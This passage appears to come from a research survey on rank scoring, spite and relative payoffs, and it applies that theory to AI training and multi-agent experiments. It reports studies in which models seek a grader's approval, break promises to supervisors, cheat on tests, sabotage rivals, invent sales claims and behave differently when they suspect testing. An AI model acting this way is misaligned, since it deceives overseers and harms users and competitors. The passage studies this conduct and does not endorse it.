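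A small mistake about objectives can also make a contest's design inefficient. In the worked example of Lazear and Rosen's tournament, the efficient prize gap was 2. If each worker also valued winning itself as much as an extra prize of 1, that gap would have the same effect as a gap of 3, and both would work harder than is efficient.

### Why a security level survives

In the only pure equilibrium of the show of hands, Bob raises his hand, Alice and Charlie keep theirs down, and Alice wins. This prediction assumes that Charlie cares only about winning. If he would rather see Alice lose, he can raise his hand too, which brings the count to two and gives Bob the win. Charlie loses either way, so raising his hand doesn't hurt his own chances.

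Alice can still guarantee herself a 50% chance of winning by tossing a coin that the others can't see. That guarantee depends only on the rules and her own wish to win, so Bob's and Charlie's reasons for raising or lowering their hands don't matter.

She shouldn't necessarily toss the coin, though. If she is sure that Bob will raise his hand and thinks there is a 10% chance that Charlie wants her to lose, she wins 90% of the time by keeping her hand down. Tossing the coin is better only if that chance is above 50%.

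When two players are scored by rank, each player's security level, the payoff it can guarantee whatever its rival does, equals its equilibrium payoff. A player can therefore protect itself against a rival with a different objective without giving up any of its equilibrium payoff. With more players, a player's equilibrium payoff may be far above its security level.

Even with two agents, an agent that cares about its absolute score can be unable to guarantee anything close to the best score it might get. In Build or Sabotage, building is the dominant strategy for such an agent, so it should build regardless of what its rival wants. It then scores 10 if the rival builds and 2 if the rival sabotages, which makes its security level 2.

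A security level also requires a complete list of the rivals' possible actions. If a rival can tamper with the grader and the payoff table leaves that action out, the guarantee may fail.

### When rivals can see an agent's objective

Many economists have studied which objectives would survive if selection favoured players with higher absolute payoffs. The surviving objective may not be to maximise absolute payoff, because a player's objective affects what its rivals do if they know about it.

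In the earlier Cournot example, where the price is 12 minus combined output, a firm that maximizes relative payoff makes 6 units whatever its rival does. If the rival knows this and wants to maximize absolute profit, its best response is to make 3 units.

| First firm's objective | Second firm's objective | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute profit | Absolute profit | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
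| Relative payoff, visible | Absolute profit | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Relative payoff, hidden | Absolute profit | 6 and 4 | 2 | 12 and 8 |
| Relative payoff | Relative payoff | 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The firm with the visible objective earns more absolute profit than it would by pursuing absolute profit, because its objective works as a commitment. A firm that wanted only absolute profit could announce that it would produce 6 units, but its rival would have no reason to believe it, because if the rival then produced 3, the firm would do better to produce 4.5.

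If the objective is hidden, the rival expects an ordinary competitor and produces 4 units. The spiteful firm then earns 12 instead of 16, but still finishes ahead of its rival, which earns 8. Hidden spite therefore loses if selection compares a firm's profit with the average of a large population, but wins if selection compares its profit with its rival's.

In *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (2000), Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi found conditions under which this advantage holds more generally. Some of their players care only about their absolute payoff, while others also care how it compares with other players' payoffs, and everyone knows which players are which. In several classes of games, the players who care about comparisons earn higher absolute payoffs than the others in the same game, though not necessarily higher than they would have earned without that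 concern.

The difference matters when firms compete on price. Suppose two firms with no costs sell similar products, and each sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If both maximize absolute profit, each charges 4 and earns 32. If one firm visibly maximizes relative payoff instead, it charges 3, and its rival, still maximizing absolute profit, cuts its price to 3.75. The spiteful firm then earns 29.25, which is more than its rival's profit of about 28.1 but less than the 32 it would earn if both maximized absolute profit.

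A little visible concern for the rival has the opposite effect. If a firm gives its rival's profit a weight of 0.2, it charges about 4.22 and the rival raises its price too. The firm earns about 32.1, slightly more than before, while its rival earns about 32.9. Selection on absolute profit would favour this firm over one that ignored its rival's profit, but selection on rank would not. Visible spite raises a firm's profit in the output example because the rival responds by producing less, whereas here the rival responds by cutting its own price.

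Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel proved in *What to Maximize if You Must* (2007) that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's objective away from its absolute payoff, some amount of distortion raises that payoff because of how opponents respond. Selection on absolute payoff therefore doesn't lead a population to pursue absolute payoff.

It doesn't lead to unlimited spite either. If firms in the output example can pursue only absolute profit or relative payoff, and their objectives are visible, a firm that pursues relative payoff earns more against a profit-seeking firm (18 rather than 16) but less against another spiteful firm (0 rather than 9). In a large population that meets in random pairs, the two objectives earn the same when 2 in 11 firms are spiteful, and the average profit is then about 14.7.

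If a firm can instead subtract any share of its rival's profit, the stable share is one third, where no firm gains by becoming more or less spiteful. Each firm then makes 4.5 units and earns 13.5, but each would earn 16 if they all gave up spite.

### When they can't

In these cases, players could see one another's preferences perfectly. In 2001, Ok and Vega-Redondo studied players who can't. They found conditions under which concern for one's own absolute payoff is stable in a large population whose members meet in small random groups. Strangers don't treat a spiteful newcomer any differently, so its spite lowers its own payoff without any offsetting gain.

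In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya model players who meet in random pairs and see each other's preferences always, never or with some probability. If players never see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in absolute payoffs, and every strict equilibrium is stable.

If preferences are always visible and can take any form, as Dekel and colleagues assume, a stable outcome must be efficient. Suppose every firm produces 4 units and earns 16. A newcomer could produce 4 against existing firms but 3 against other newcomers, and earn 18 whenever two newcomers met. Newcomers would then spread. In the calculation where firms settle on a wasteful amount of spite, a firm can only choose how much of its rival's profit to subtract, so it cannot adopt the newcomer's strategy. The set of objectives that training or mutation can produce therefore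 matters as much as whether rivals can see those objectives.

Partial observability can be enough to support spite. Suppose the rival recognizes a firm that maximizes relative payoff with probability p, and otherwise produces 4 units. The firm's average profit is 18p + 12(1 − p), which exceeds 16 only if p is above two thirds. Milder spite can be profitable at a much lower probability of recognition. A firm that subtracts only 5% of its rival's profit, and can tell whether the rival has recognized it, earns about 16.25 when recognized and 15.99 when not. Its average profit exceeds 16 even if the rival recognizes it only one time in ten.

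Dekel and colleagues found the same sensitivity. Some inefficient strict equilibria are stable when players cannot see each other's preferences, but stop being stable if there is any chance, however small, that they can.

### One act of sabotage

An agent's rivals usually have to infer its objective from its behaviour. Suppose an agent in Build or Sabotage sabotages a builder, scoring 8 to its rival's 2 when it could have had a 10–10 tie. If the agent wants a high absolute score, fear of the rival can't explain this, because building scores more whatever the rival does. But the agent might want a bigger lead, or first place, or the approval of a grader that it thinks rewards winning. It might also have misread the payoffs.

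More matches of the same kind would help rule out a random slip, but the other explanations predict sabotage every time. To tell those explanations apart, an experimenter has to change the conditions so that they predict different behavior.

| Change to the game | Wants a bigger lead | Wants first place | Wants the grader's approval | Misread the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the agent 20 points ahead | Sabotages | Has no reason to sabotage | Depends on what it thinks the grader rewards | May sabotage |
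| Explain the payoffs again and swap the actions' labels | Sabotages | Sabotages | Sabotages | Probably stops |
| Convince the agent that the grader rewards the joint total | Sabotages | Sabotages | Builds | May sabotage |

With a 20-point head start, the agent wins 30–10 by building and 28–2 by sabotaging, so sabotage increases its lead without changing its place. The earlier choice between options X and Y would also distinguish an agent that wants first place, which would take X because it is more likely to win, from one that wants a bigger lead, which would take Y.

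Wanting a bigger lead does not count as spite under every definition. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as a terminal preference (one held for its own sake) for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions. An agent that maximizes relative payoff may not care what its rival wants. If the rival were known to want a low score, an agent that is spiteful in this sense would build, because sabotage would give the rival what it wants, while an agent that wanted a bigger lead would still sabotage.

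The last row of the table is the hardest to carry out. An experimenter can write in the prompt that the grader rewards the joint total, but a capable model may not believe it, or may treat the statement as a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how evaluators judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they know they are being tested. The models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models, even though they were misleading about how often each one misbehaved.

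### What trained models pursue

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) change a model's beliefs about its grader without putting anything in the prompt. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developer wants if the grader rewards exactly that, so the experiment has to make what the grader rewards conflict with what the developer wants.

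Højmark and colleagues did this by training two copies of a model on synthetic articles, memos and textbooks:

1. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that prefers one way of writing code and a developer that prefers the alternative.
2. For the other copy, the documents reverse these preferences.
3. Both copies then do the same coding tasks.
4. The difference in how often they write code in the first way shows whose preference they follow.

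Suppose the first copy uses a style 80% of the time when the grader supposedly likes it, and the second uses it 30% of the time when the developer supposedly likes it. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, not how AI models behave, so the models have no example to imitate.

The experimenters first trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law preferred one coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted that style. Its behaviour changed by about as much whichever authority the documents described, so the change didn't reveal whom it was trying to please. The experimenters therefore switched to describing two conflicting preferences. With this design, three models trained to please the user, the grader or the leadership were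 tested on short Python tasks, and each showed the largest gap in favour of the authority it was trained to please.

The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a run of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, while preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

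Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't complete its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

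The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. But believing that its grader rewarded honesty almost stopped it from being dishonest. The early version broke fewer promises after reading the documents, whichever belief it was given, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

Training a model to cheat on its tests also made it more sensitive to the grader. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on coding style rose from 33 to 86 points. In a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) add that a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat less thoroughly changed much less.

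This is good evidence that the late o3 version acted on its beliefs about the grader in these tasks, but weaker evidence about what the model ultimately wanted. The measure can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification and protect some other goal. The two would behave differently once the grader could no longer affect them.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Olmo and o3 were trained differently, so the two results are compatible, but we can't assume that this kind of training always makes models more reward-seeking.

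A model may also have different objectives in different settings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks, but it did no worse than the regular version on ethical tests unrelated to hacking or grading. It also helped with requests it normally refused if the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible.

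These experiments involve one model and its grader, with no rivals competing for rank, but they are still relevant to what would happen if a developer changed the scoring rule. An agent that sabotages because it thinks its grader rewards wins should stop when it learns that the grader now rewards absolute score, but an agent that has developed a lasting preference for beating its rivals may continue. Because the early and late versions of o3 responded so differently to the same beliefs, a rival that had worked out the early version's objective could have been badly wrong about the late version's.

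### How unrewarded traits spread

Training can also strengthen habits that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average level changes between generations.

Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If an answer's own trait score never changes, the average level T of the trait changes by

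ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the two. The trait spreads if the answers that have it become more likely on average, whether or not the trait is what made them successful. Suppose 20% of answers flatter the user, and a training step makes those answers 10% more likely on average. Flattery then rises to 22%, even if the grader checks only whether the facts are right.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which learned to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint that named one of the options, and the grader rewarded only correct answers. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. After 100 training steps, the researchers tested the models on questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed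 almost every wrong hint. The equation closely tracked how this tendency grew.

The scoring rule had rewarded correct arithmetic throughout. Following the hint had only coincided with reward, but the habit persisted when it led to wrong answers. The same could happen under rank scoring if a particular way of treating rivals usually coincided with winning.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), van der Weij and colleagues develop a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it on different models and training pipelines.

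*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and gives a simple model of why this might happen. On each task, an agent can either use a trick specific to the task or reason about what the grader wants. Both can eventually reach a perfect score, and whichever the agent uses more improves faster. With only one task, the trick may improve quickly enough to take over. With a hundred tasks, practice at reasoning about the grader on one may help with the other 99, while most of the tricks are useless on other tasks. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the tasks have to be before it takes over.

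The model assumes that reasoning about the grader gives some advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the tricks do. Readers of the post objected that the model ignores how hard each skill is to learn. One also noted that arithmetic carries over well between tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. Varied training could therefore favour general competence over reward-seeking.

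### Could training produce spite?

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict involving AI systems, worries that spiteful AIs would be more willing to enter conflicts that hurt everyone, or would cause suffering because they valued it. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests that training might select for spite because it is useful as a commitment, or because it is a proxy for behaviour that scores well.

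Like the visible firm's advantage in the Cournot example, the first possibility depends on rivals recognizing the spite and backing down. But the Center's researchers themselves expect other agents to react little to changes in an AI's level of spite, partly because those agents may not know what determines its preferences. If that is right, training is less likely to produce spite as a commitment.

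*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* considers the danger that competitors would offer worse deals to an AI that seemed less spiteful. In the Cournot example, if a visibly spiteful firm switched to pursuing profit, its profit would fall from 18 to 16 against a profit-seeking rival but rise from 0 to 9 against a spiteful one. If rivals can't see the change, they won't exploit it, which strengthens the case for reducing spite. The report judges that reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

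The second possibility fits rank scoring more closely. If an agent trains only on Build or Sabotage and is rewarded for winning, a desire to harm rivals earns the same score as a desire to finish first, a desire to please the grader or a habit of choosing the second action. Training therefore doesn't favor any of them over the others, and which one the agent ends up with depends on which was most likely at the start.

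More varied training would separate these objectives. In a game where an agent loses first place by harming a rival, an agent with a taste for harm does worse than one that simply wants to win. In a game that rewards absolute score, both would do worse than an agent that worked out what the grader was rewarding. So varied training may remove a general taste for harm but leave an agent that harms rivals whenever doing so is rewarded. Such an agent isn't spiteful in the Center's sense, but its victims would see little difference as long as agents were scored by rank.

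An agent could still keep a preference for harming others that it acquired early, especially if it learned to hide that preference when harm didn't benefit it. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that findings about how early goals influence later ones would change its view of how valuable this work is. It says that concrete tests for spite still need to be developed, and asks which kinds of punishment an AI should be willing to use. An AI that never punished anyone couldn't deter attacks, but rewarding it for punishing others might teach it to value revenge.

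## Experiments with agents trained or tested against one another

Researchers make AI agents compete in several ways, and only some of them amount to rank scoring. How much of the theory applies depends on whether the other agents' actions affect an agent's score, and whether that agent can affect their results.

| Arrangement | What the score depends on | Can an agent lower a rival's result? |
|---|---|---|
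| Self-play: a policy plays a copy of itself | The outcome of the match | Usually |
| League: a policy plays a pool of policies | Its win rate or Elo-style rating in the pool | Usually |
| GRPO with an absolute grader | Each answer's own quality | No |
| GRPO with a judge that compares answers | How many of the model's other answers it beats | Only by influencing the judge |
| Duels between different models | The judges' verdict on two answers | Only by influencing the judges |
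| A prompt that announces a contest | Whatever the prompt describes, often with no real payoff | Depends on the task |

### Self-play and leagues

In self-play, an agent trains against itself, an earlier copy of itself or a close relative. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) credits self-play with breakthroughs in backgammon, chess, Go and the video game StarCraft II. Even when two learners' strategies cycle, their average play can approach an equilibrium. Fictitious self-play builds on this by training each new agent against the average of its opponents' past policies. Another method, Policy Space Response Oracles, repeatedly computes an equilibrium mixture of the agents in a population, trains a new agent against that mixture and adds it to the population.

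A league is a population of this kind, usually including frozen copies of earlier agents. It is meant to keep an agent from forgetting how to beat older opponents as it improves against the latest one.

Kumar and colleagues tested a simple version in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which short programs called warriors share a computer's memory and compete only by trying to crash one another. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and modifies the warriors. At every moment the surviving warriors share a fixed reward equally. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through a battle, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5. As long as one warrior survives, the total is constant, so maximizing this reward is the same as maximizing relative payoff.

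In each round, the researchers evolved a new warrior to beat earlier champions. When they increased the number of past champions used in training from one to ten, rock-paper-scissors cycles among champions fell by 77%. This supports the prediction that training against old opponents reduces cycling.

The champions also improved against 317 human-written warriors they had not met in training. Because the human warriors never change, win rates against them can be used to measure progress. Warriors evolved in a single round against one human opponent beat or tied only 28% of human warriors on average. This comparison is less controlled than the one between short and long histories, because the later champions also went through more rounds of evolution.

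Self-play can hide differences that matter against other opponents. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), differences in risk-taking cancelled out when copies of the same model competed. When different models competed, the more aggressive GPT-5.4 won 31% of the time, while the more cautious Gemini and Qwen models won 8% and 12%. GPT-5.4 won more often, but its average winning stack shrank from 413 to 130, which a win rate alone would not show.

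### Why GRPO is not a contest between answers

GRPO looks like a contest because it compares a model's answers with one another. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it with its DeepSeekMath model. In the version for questions with checkable answers, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, a verifier gives each answer a reward R of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm then turns each reward into an advantage,

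(R − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If six are correct, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. In both cases the eight advantages add up to zero, as relative payoffs do.

In GRPO, the verifier sets the rewards before the answers are compared. Making one answer worse doesn't raise another's reward, and a correct answer always gets a higher advantage than a wrong one. If the model answered correctly every time, all the advantages would be zero and no answer would be penalized. The group's mean reward estimates how hard the question is for the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs many more answers per question than other methods because the advantage depends entirely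 on comparing answers within the group.

Dividing by the standard deviation can still produce something like rank scoring. In a group of two, the better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap between them. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) analyses what GRPO favours in groups of two. Suppose a safe style of answer always scores 5, while a risky style scores 6 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The risky style averages only 3.6, but it beats the safe one 60% of the time, so groups of two push the model towards it. In a large group, one answer barely affects the mean or the spread, and the safe style gets the higher advantage on average. Group size can therefore determine whether GRPO favours the risky style, even though the grader's scores are absolute.

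### When a judge compares the answers

An answer's reward can also come from comparing it with other answers. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a round-robin version in which an AI judge compares every pair of answers in a group and each answer's reward is its win rate. The same answer can then earn 1 in a weak group and 0 in a strong one. Without ties, the average reward is always 1/2, however good the answers are. The method is a form of self-play because the model's policy competes against itself. If the judge prefers style A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy may cycle among them. Answers still can't alter each other, but the judge reads two at once, so an answer could in principle gain by including text that lowers the judge's opinion of the other answer.

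The case for accepting these risks resembles Lazear and Rosen's argument that comparing two workers is often easier than measuring either one. An AI judge that marks travel plans or research reports may score every answer in a group between 0.8 and 0.9, and Zhang and colleagues found that random variation in a judge's marks could be about as large as the differences between answers. GRPO then divides by a small standard deviation, which magnifies the noise. Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a knockout tournament. The judge first seeds the answers by comparing each with a reference answer, so that the best ones don't meet too early. It also compares each pair in both orders, because AI judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

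In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed only how a judge's feedback became a reward, which makes their experiment a direct test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports, with eight attempts per question and the same judge, data and number of training steps for every method. They then scored the trained models on a separate benchmark. The averages in the table are calculated from their results.

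| Reward in training | Benchmark score after one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 32.1 | – |
| Absolute scores, average of five methods | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Absolute scores, best method | 42.8 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Repeated tournaments, average of ten settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Repeated tournaments, best setting | 52.3 | 55.1 |

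After one pass of training, relative rewards gave clearly better results than absolute ones, as Lazear and Rosen's argument would suggest. After two, the best absolute method matched the win-rate method, but another absolute method had dropped back to the untrained model's level. The best tournament result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament settings and only one version of the win-rate method. The average tournament setting beat the win-rate method by about one point, and each result comes from a single training run. The same AI model judged the answers in training and on the benchmark, so some of the gain may reflect biases in how that model judges, though the researchers report that the method also worked with other judges.

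The tournament reward measures an answer only against others in its group, so it wasn't used to track progress. Watson and Pollack found the same problem in coevolution.

Training also takes longer with comparisons. It took about 11 hours with absolute scores, 89 hours with all pairs compared, and 68 hours with the tournament setting that did best after one pass. *ArenaFlow* (2026) reports a smaller gap on a travel-planning benchmark, where ordinary GRPO took 57 minutes and a method that compares all pairs of final answers took just over two hours.

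### Duels in which the loser learns from the winner

Different models can also train on the results of duels. Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, use pools of models that compete and judge one another:

1. An algorithm picks an instruction, favouring ones that have recently produced informative duels.
2. Two models answer it.
3. The other models mark both answers from 1 to 10, and marks from models with a high reputation count for more.
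4. The winner's reputation rises and the loser's falls, much as in the Elo system.
5. Every model in the pool trains to prefer the winning answers from all the duels.

In this training, a model gets no separate reward for winning a duel. A higher reputation changes which opponents it faces later and how much its judgments count, but the loser learns from the winning answer too. The method therefore resembles imitation among Vega-Redondo's firms. But one answer doesn't make another worse the way one firm's output lowered its rivals' profits, so there is no reason to expect the same decline.

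The models improved on outside tests. The method had the highest average in each of three pools across 12 benchmarks covering science, reasoning, code and other skills. It beat the strongest alternative training method by up to 7.4%.

This doesn't show that rank scoring is better than absolute scoring, because some of the alternatives also used duels. The main novelty is the choice of instructions. If both models always succeed or always fail, they learn nothing from a duel, which is the loss of gradient that Watson and Pollack described. Hahn and colleagues found that their algorithm concentrated on more informative instructions. In another version of the method, the models train with GRPO, using their peers' marks as rewards, so no duel has to decide a winner.

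### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the one the majority chose.

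The table shows results for the version that also trained the models to predict the audience's thoughts. Another AI model checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
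| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misconduct, including populism and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, rose in nine of ten combinations of model and measure, even though the prompts told the models to be truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, which became both more popular and more accurate. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The largest relative increase, which El and Zou report as 188.6%, is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The trained Llama model was also more persuasive to real people, who chose its sales pitch in 56% of 925 comparisons.

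These results fit the prediction that a prize for winning also rewards ways of winning that the organizer doesn't value. In one example, a trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The simulated customers judged only the pitches, so an invented detail could help and was not penalized.

But the study doesn't isolate the effect of competition. The two messages came from the same model, neither could harm the other, and there was no comparison group trained on absolute ratings from the same audience. The audience might have rewarded the same invented claims if it had rated each message separately.

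Selection can have such effects even when agents know nothing about a contest. In one condition of *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), market selection produced agents that wrote less and were less accurate, although nobody had told them how payment worked or given them any feedback. The same study describes an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

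### Telling agents that only one can win

Researchers can set up a contest between models with a prompt instead of training. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models debate a question over several rounds. In the competitive version, they told the models in the prompt that the debate was a zero-sum game with only one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. The baseline was an ordinary debate among the same models. Another version added a fair judge, which commented on the quality of each proposal after every round.

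| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | One winner | One winner and a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult search questions | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Open research questions | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The researchers also scored the debaters for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims about their own work and attacks on others. The combined score rose from 0.07 to 0.19 on the search questions, but from 0.27 to 1.18 on the essays, which had no correct answer. The fair judge reduced the score on every task, to 0.71 for the essays. The judge also made the essays more factual, but accuracy on the search questions fell by half.

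This experiment is the closest of the group to a single-winner rank payoff, and its result agrees with the prediction that players will spend effort on winning even when that effort doesn't help with the task. However, the competitive prompt introduced both a contest and a threat of removal. Ma and colleagues didn't test a prompt that threatened to remove every agent below a fixed standard, so we can't tell how much of the change came from rank. The agents also received no actual prize, and they may have been acting out a role suggested by the prompt's dramatic wording.

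A small change in wording sharply reduced cheating in a chess task from *CheatBench* (2026). Agents were first asked to beat the best chess algorithms, then asked instead to show their chess ability with other players. Removing the demand to beat the best may not have reduced cheating only by making the task less competitive, because that demand may also have been impossible to meet honestly.

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), AI merchants under pressure to win often made false claims about their products even when told to be honest. They did so in 82–99% of cases without an honesty instruction, depending on the model, and in 43–93% with one. The only wording that helped substantially was a warning that described the penalty to the merchant's reputation, and it worked on just two of the four models named. All of these figures come from a competitive setting, so they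 don't show how often the merchants would have lied without the pressure.

Misconduct doesn't always help an agent win a contest. *MemeEconomy* (2026) put ten agents in a tournament in which they chose content to post on online forums and could see one another's standings. The three agents that chose harmful content least often took the top three places, and the two that chose it most often finished last. Nine of the ten would have earned more without their harmful choices, partly because the forums sometimes removed such posts. Yet the agents didn't stop when they were penalised. They chose harmful content 63% of the time after a removal and 35% after a round without one. An equilibrium analysis that assumed best responses would have predicted far fewer harmful choices.

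### Changing only the payoff formula

Build or Sabotage predicts that agents will harm a rival when their payoff depends on the difference between their scores, but not when it depends only on their own. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, tested this with pairs of agents that worked on separate tasks in a shared system, where each could set back the other's work. An agent with score S against a rival with score S′ received either S or

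50 + (S − S′)/2.

Three models each played 52 trials per condition. None harmed its rival when its payoff was its own score. When the payoff was relative, GLM-5 harmed its rival in 6 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 20 and DeepSeek V3.2 in 3, but only the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was statistically significant. The effect was much larger when the list of options also stated what the harmful action would achieve. GLM-5 then harmed its rival in 0 trials when its payoff was its own score and 18 when it was relative, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3 and 52, and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6 and 48.

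The direction matches the theory, but the theory doesn't explain why the rate ranged from 6% to 100%. If the agents had maximized their payoffs, telling them something they could work out for themselves would have made little difference. The design may also have encouraged sabotage, because the agent that started behind never managed to finish its own task and so had little else to try.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, harmed no rival in a combined 100 trials, even though harming one would have raised their payoffs. Their stated reasons mostly concerned harm and fairness. Kanchi cautions that Opus 5.5 may have recognized that it was being tested. An analyst who assumed that these models would maximize the announced payoff would have predicted the wrong outcome.

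### Bidders who learn to spend less

Agents can also avoid waste when a game leaves room for joint gains. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. Each agent received a share equal to its bid divided by the total of all bids, and paid what it bid. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents, an agent that bids x against y has a payoff of

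2x/(x + y) − x.

This is the formula for a Tullock contest with a prize of 2, except that the agents divide the prize instead of one winning it all. In the Nash equilibrium, each agent bids 0.5 and has a payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource, but its payoff rises to 0.9.

When the prompt told agents to maximize their payoff in the current round only, repeated play led to the Nash equilibrium. Another prompt covered ten rounds and explained that everyone would gain if all bids fell together. It also advised agents to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids from others and punish anyone who took advantage. With this prompt, two agents cut their bids and ended up close to the best joint outcome.

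The agents were told how to cooperate, so the experiment shows that they could carry out such a plan, not that they would have found it alone. When a prompt asked for the highest total over many rounds without this advice, they changed their bids only slowly. Yao and colleagues also fitted the agents' behaviour with a model in which each agent gives some weight to the others' payoffs. That weight fell as the last round approached and dropped to nearly zero after a rival stopped cooperating. With more than two agents, cooperation depended on seeing each rival's bid. Agents that could see only the total of the bids didn't approach the best joint outcome.

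All these agents had absolute payoffs. Under relative payoff or rank, the advice to cut bids together would have been useless, because two agents are tied whether they both bid 0.1 or both bid 0.5. With relative payoff, their bids would add up to the full value of the resource, as in the Tullock contest.

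## Developers competing for leaderboard places

A developer competing for a place on a leaderboard chooses how much to invest in training data, computing time and particular skills, and its gains depend on what its rivals release. In 2026, researchers published several economic models to study whether this competition can reach an equilibrium, and whether users end up with AI models that have different strengths or many that are good at the same things.

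### Buying points on a benchmark

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, start from the fact that most language-model benchmarks now supply only test questions and leave the training to the developer. A developer can therefore raise its score by training on material that resembles the test, even if this makes the model no better at anything else. Their game has two stages:

1. The benchmark's designer announces how it will test the models.
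2. The developers see the rules, and all choose at the same time how much benchmark-specific training to do.

Each model has an underlying capability θ, which the developers know and the designer doesn't. With benchmark-specific effort e, the model scores v(θ, e). The developer's payoff is

R_rank − c(e),

where R_rank is the reward for its place and c(e) is the cost of its effort. The designer wants the final order to match the order of capability, but can't change the rewards, which come from outside in the form of users and attention.

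Chen and colleagues make three main assumptions about scores:

- At equal effort, a more capable model scores higher.
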